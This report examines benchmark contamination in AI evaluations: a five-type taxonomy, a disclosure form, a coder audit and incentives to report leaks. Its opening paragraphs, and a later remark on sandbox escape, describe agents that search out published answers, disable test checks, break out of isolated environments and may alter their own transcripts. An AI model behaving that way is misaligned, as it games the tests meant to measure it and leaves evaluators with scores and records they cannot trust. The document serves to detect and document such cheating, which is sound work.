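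Agents can also find answers in the files and software they use for a task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe cases from the records of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up or installed newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they searched for published solutions. These lookups helped models solve the task in at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Hamin and Edelman distinguish such cases from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a test.

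Evaluators can look for both in the transcript, the log of what the model did during the test. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models score them using a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Agents have also broken out of isolated environments, so cutting off web access doesn't guarantee that the answers are out of reach.

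### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the safeguards that fail to stop them. They define five types and call them all "contamination", including leaks during a test. The table applies these types to the Ostrey lighthouse benchmark, an invented example.

| Type | Example | What an item record can hold | What depends on the model or the test run |
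|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contains a copy or translation of the lighthouse question | Release history, web exposure, canary string | Whether this model trained on a copy |
| Derivative | The training data contains the harbour board's report | Source document and its date | Whether this model trained on the report |
| Temporal | A question asks for a prediction about the harbour, and the training data already contains the outcome | Date the outcome became public | The model's training cutoff |
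| Distributional | The training data contains thousands of questions about the number of years between two events | Template family, and the program that generated the item, if any | The model's scores on original and altered versions |
| Acquired | An agent finds the answer on a web page during the test | Web pages known to contain the answer | The tools, blocked sites and transcript of that run |

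Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, and derivative if not. A paraphrase of the item is direct contamination, while the report behind the item is derivative. Keeping the test private therefore prevents only direct contamination. The harbour board's report may still be in the training data, and a private question may still follow a familiar pattern.

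The rule works badly for coincidental duplicates. For example, if a model happens to write a HumanEval task without copying it, keeping HumanEval private would not have prevented the duplicate, so the rule does not count it as direct contamination. Yet the definition of direct contamination covers the item "in any form".

Angulo and colleagues also say that a benchmark's maker can assess the first four types once, at release, and that the result stays the same in later use. That is true only if the training corpus is fixed. The next model may train on a newer crawl, so the evaluator has to recheck the last column of the table for every model, or for every run in the case of acquired contamination.

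### The disclosure form

The researchers turned the five types into a form that accompanies a published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** the score for each subgroup of items, with the number of items and a confidence interval
- **Elicitation budget:** the software that ran the test and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them
- **Contamination controls:** one of four entries for each type of contamination ("controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable")
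- **Regeneration:** whether the benchmark's maker has published a procedure for generating new items

The first two fields describe the score as a whole. A model may do well on average but badly on rare diseases, for example, or need 50 attempts to reach a score that another reaches in one.

One of the paper's worked examples is a clinical-genomics benchmark for agents. Its contamination field has these entries.

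| Type | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Controlled | The scored questions are not public with their answers, and the files carry a canary string |
| Derivative | Not controlled | The questions come from published case reports |
| Temporal | Unknown | Outsiders cannot verify the developers' stated cutoffs |
| Distributional | Not controlled | The benchmark measures the difference between standard and harder versions |
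| Acquired | Controlled | The network was off and the evaluator reviewed the transcripts |

The last entry breaks the form's rules. An evaluator has to consider whether an agent might find the answer in the test environment, on the web, or outside the environment after breaking its isolation. "Controlled" is correct only if the evaluator has dealt with every place that applies. For escape from the environment, this means monitoring the boundary from outside, because an agent that breaks out may also alter its own transcript. Nobody monitored the boundary in this example, so the entry should be "unknown". The software that checks completed forms flags the problem, and the paper points it out.

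"Controlled" can also overstate how well the items are protected. A canary string works only if developers choose to exclude the files that contain it, so the first entry depends mainly on how well the benchmark's maker has kept the answers private.

### Why "unknown" is an allowed entry

An independent evaluator cannot search the training data of most commercial models. If the form allowed only "controlled" and "not controlled", the evaluator would have to guess or leave the field blank, and a blank doesn't show whether anyone considered the question. Requiring certainty would also penalize people who admit they don't know.

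Angulo and colleagues ask for a reason with each "unknown": the evaluator can't verify the fact, the evaluator didn't check, or someone knows the answer but is keeping it confidential. For direct, derivative and temporal contamination, the developer often has the missing information. For the other two types, "unknown" usually means the evaluator didn't check, since anyone can test a model on altered questions, and evaluators have their own transcripts.

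The option also lets evaluators avoid reporting leakage by entering "unknown" for all five types. The checking software warns about this but accepts the form as valid, so readers have to decide how much to trust the score.

### An audit by two outside coders

Angulo and colleagues collected 41 existing documents (12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports) to find out how much they disclose. Two coders who had not helped design the form or its manual read the documents independently, looking only at the first capability score in each main text. They rated each of eight variables 2 if the document gave all the required information, 1 if it gave some and 0 if it gave none, or marked the variable as not applicable.

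The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers used a weighted version, which treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. The table also gives AC2, a measure that rare entries distort less. The agreement columns cover 29 documents, because the researchers left out those the coders practised on and those that either coder judged unsuitable. The disclosure columns cover 38 documents, except in the row for acquired contamination, which covers only the 21 in which the model could reach information outside its weights.

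| Variable | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC2 | Fully reported | Reported at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 13% | 92% |
| Direct | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 5% | 38% |
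| Regeneration | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 11% | 50% |

No document addressed all five types. Two of the 38 documents fully reported how they controlled direct contamination, and one of the 21 did so for acquired contamination.

These rates describe one score per document, so a system card that explained its contamination checks only for its tenth benchmark would get no credit. Some rates also depend heavily on how one of the paper's authors settled the coders' disagreements. The rate for acquired contamination could have been anywhere from 0% to 45%.

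### What the low agreement means

Two coders can agree on most documents and still have a kappa of 0. Suppose each coder enters 0 for 90% of documents and 1 for the rest, at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of documents by chance, so if they actually agree on 82%, kappa is 0. This is roughly what happened with derivative and distributional contamination, which few documents mentioned. The coders mostly agreed that the information was missing, but the audit had too few positive cases to show whether they would agree on those.

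Rarity doesn't explain the low agreement on strata and acquired contamination, where AC2 also fell below the researchers' preset threshold of 0.6. For acquired contamination, 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether the variable applied. A written clarification during the study changed both coders' answers but didn't bring them into agreement. The researchers then wrote the rule about the three places where an agent might find an answer, but they have not tested it.

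The coders had to infer the test conditions from documents written for another purpose, whereas the evaluators who would normally complete the form know which software ran the test and whether the network was on. The coders' low agreement therefore doesn't show that evaluators would complete the form inconsistently. But evaluators would still have to decide whether acquired contamination applies, which the coders had trouble deciding.

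With only two coders, it's impossible to tell whether the manual was unclear or one of them read it unusually. One coder recoded five documents and agreed with their own earlier answers at a kappa of 0.84, so carelessness probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The audit didn't test whether the documents' claims were true.

### Two other kinds of card

Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed a Contamination Transparency Card in 2026, based on a review of 55 studies. According to Angulo and colleagues, the card describes a benchmark at release and sorts contamination by how closely the training text matches the test. Its four levels are exact copies, copies with superficial changes such as paraphrasing or shuffling, texts with the same meaning, and texts that share only the type of task. The first three correspond to direct contamination and the last to distributional contamination.

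The card has no category for source documents, later outcomes or answers found during a test. But it separates exact copies from translations, which the disclosure form groups under "direct", and this distinction is useful to a developer choosing a filter.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines descriptions of 635 benchmarks with more than 100,000 published scores for 5,816 models. For each score, the website shows who reported it, which test settings are missing, and whether other organizations got a different result. For example, three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

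The cards currently cover contamination only in a free-text field for limitations, which doesn't count towards a benchmark's completeness score. Reuel and colleagues name structured contamination fields as the most important near-term extension. These would record the methods used to assess exposure and detect leaks, and who could access sensitive items.

Their reporting framework lists contamination as something to document before a test begins. Angulo and colleagues object that nobody can rule out acquired contamination at that stage. The objection is correct, but the framework also has a category for logs of the test itself, so the website could add a field for leaks that an evaluator finds in those logs.

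### Who has the facts and who gains from reporting them

No single organization can complete all these records. The benchmark's maker knows where an item came from, when it was written and which version is public. The model's developer has the training data, the cutoff date, the results of any decontamination and the names of any teacher models. The evaluator knows which tools the model had, which sites were off limits and what the transcript contains. These roles can overlap. A developer that publishes scores in its own system card is also the evaluator.

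Developers and benchmark makers both have reasons not to report leakage. A developer that reports leaked items casts doubt on its own score, while a competitor that reports nothing avoids that doubt. A benchmark's maker may lose users after announcing a leak. An independent evaluator has less to lose from disclosure but usually has no access to the training data.

The evidence on reporting fits these incentives but doesn't prove that they are the cause. Reuel and colleagues had both developer and third-party scores for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' records contained none. However, a setting that a developer published elsewhere would count as missing if nobody had added it to the database. In the audit, none of the 12 system cards fully reported any of the eight variables for the score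 examined. Angulo and colleagues attribute this to limited space, since one card may cover dozens of tests.

A form doesn't change these incentives much. Evaluators report on themselves, and readers can't tell a false "controlled" from a true one unless someone asks for evidence. For acquired contamination, the evidence would be the transcript, or at least a list of the searches and pages visited. Han and colleagues published their complete logs so others could check them, but they acknowledge that released logs can spread test questions.

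Wang and colleagues recommend having all agents search the same closed collection of documents. The evaluator could remove known copies of the test from the collection beforehand. Such a test would be a weaker measure of how well an agent searches the live web.

Outsiders can also report leaks without the developer's cooperation. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) called for a public registry of contamination cases, with evidence for each, and for reviewers of scientific papers to check for contamination. The following year, a workshop began collecting such evidence in a shared database, which *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) describes. A registry helps researchers avoid benchmarks with known problems, but one may be missing because nobody has investigated that benchmark.

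### Updating labels after release

Items spread after release, so their labels go out of date. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that this happens quickly, and that even benchmarks with restricted access can reach training data indirectly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says a benchmark certified clean today may be "contaminated by tomorrow's web crawl".

The web-exposure entry for the Ostrey question records that a search on 2 June 2026 found no copy. Suppose somebody finds the question and its answer on a forum on 1 October. If the post dates from 3 September, the June entry was correct when the maker wrote it, and a score from July needs no new warning. If the post dates from 20 May, the June search missed it, and an agent with web access could have found the answer in July. The maker should therefore add a new entry with both the date of the leak and the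 date of its discovery, and keep the old entry.

An evaluator should compare the date of the leak with the model's training cutoff if the model has no search tool, and with the date of the test if it has one. A model whose training data ends in August 2026 cannot have trained on a post from 3 September, but with web search it could find that post during a test the next day.

The item and its labels need separate version numbers, because adding a newly discovered leak changes the labels but not the question or its content hash. Anyone publishing a score should give both version numbers and the test date, so that readers can look up leaks reported since then. If a benchmark's maker cannot publish a way to generate new items, Angulo and colleagues suggest setting a date after which people should no longer compare scores.
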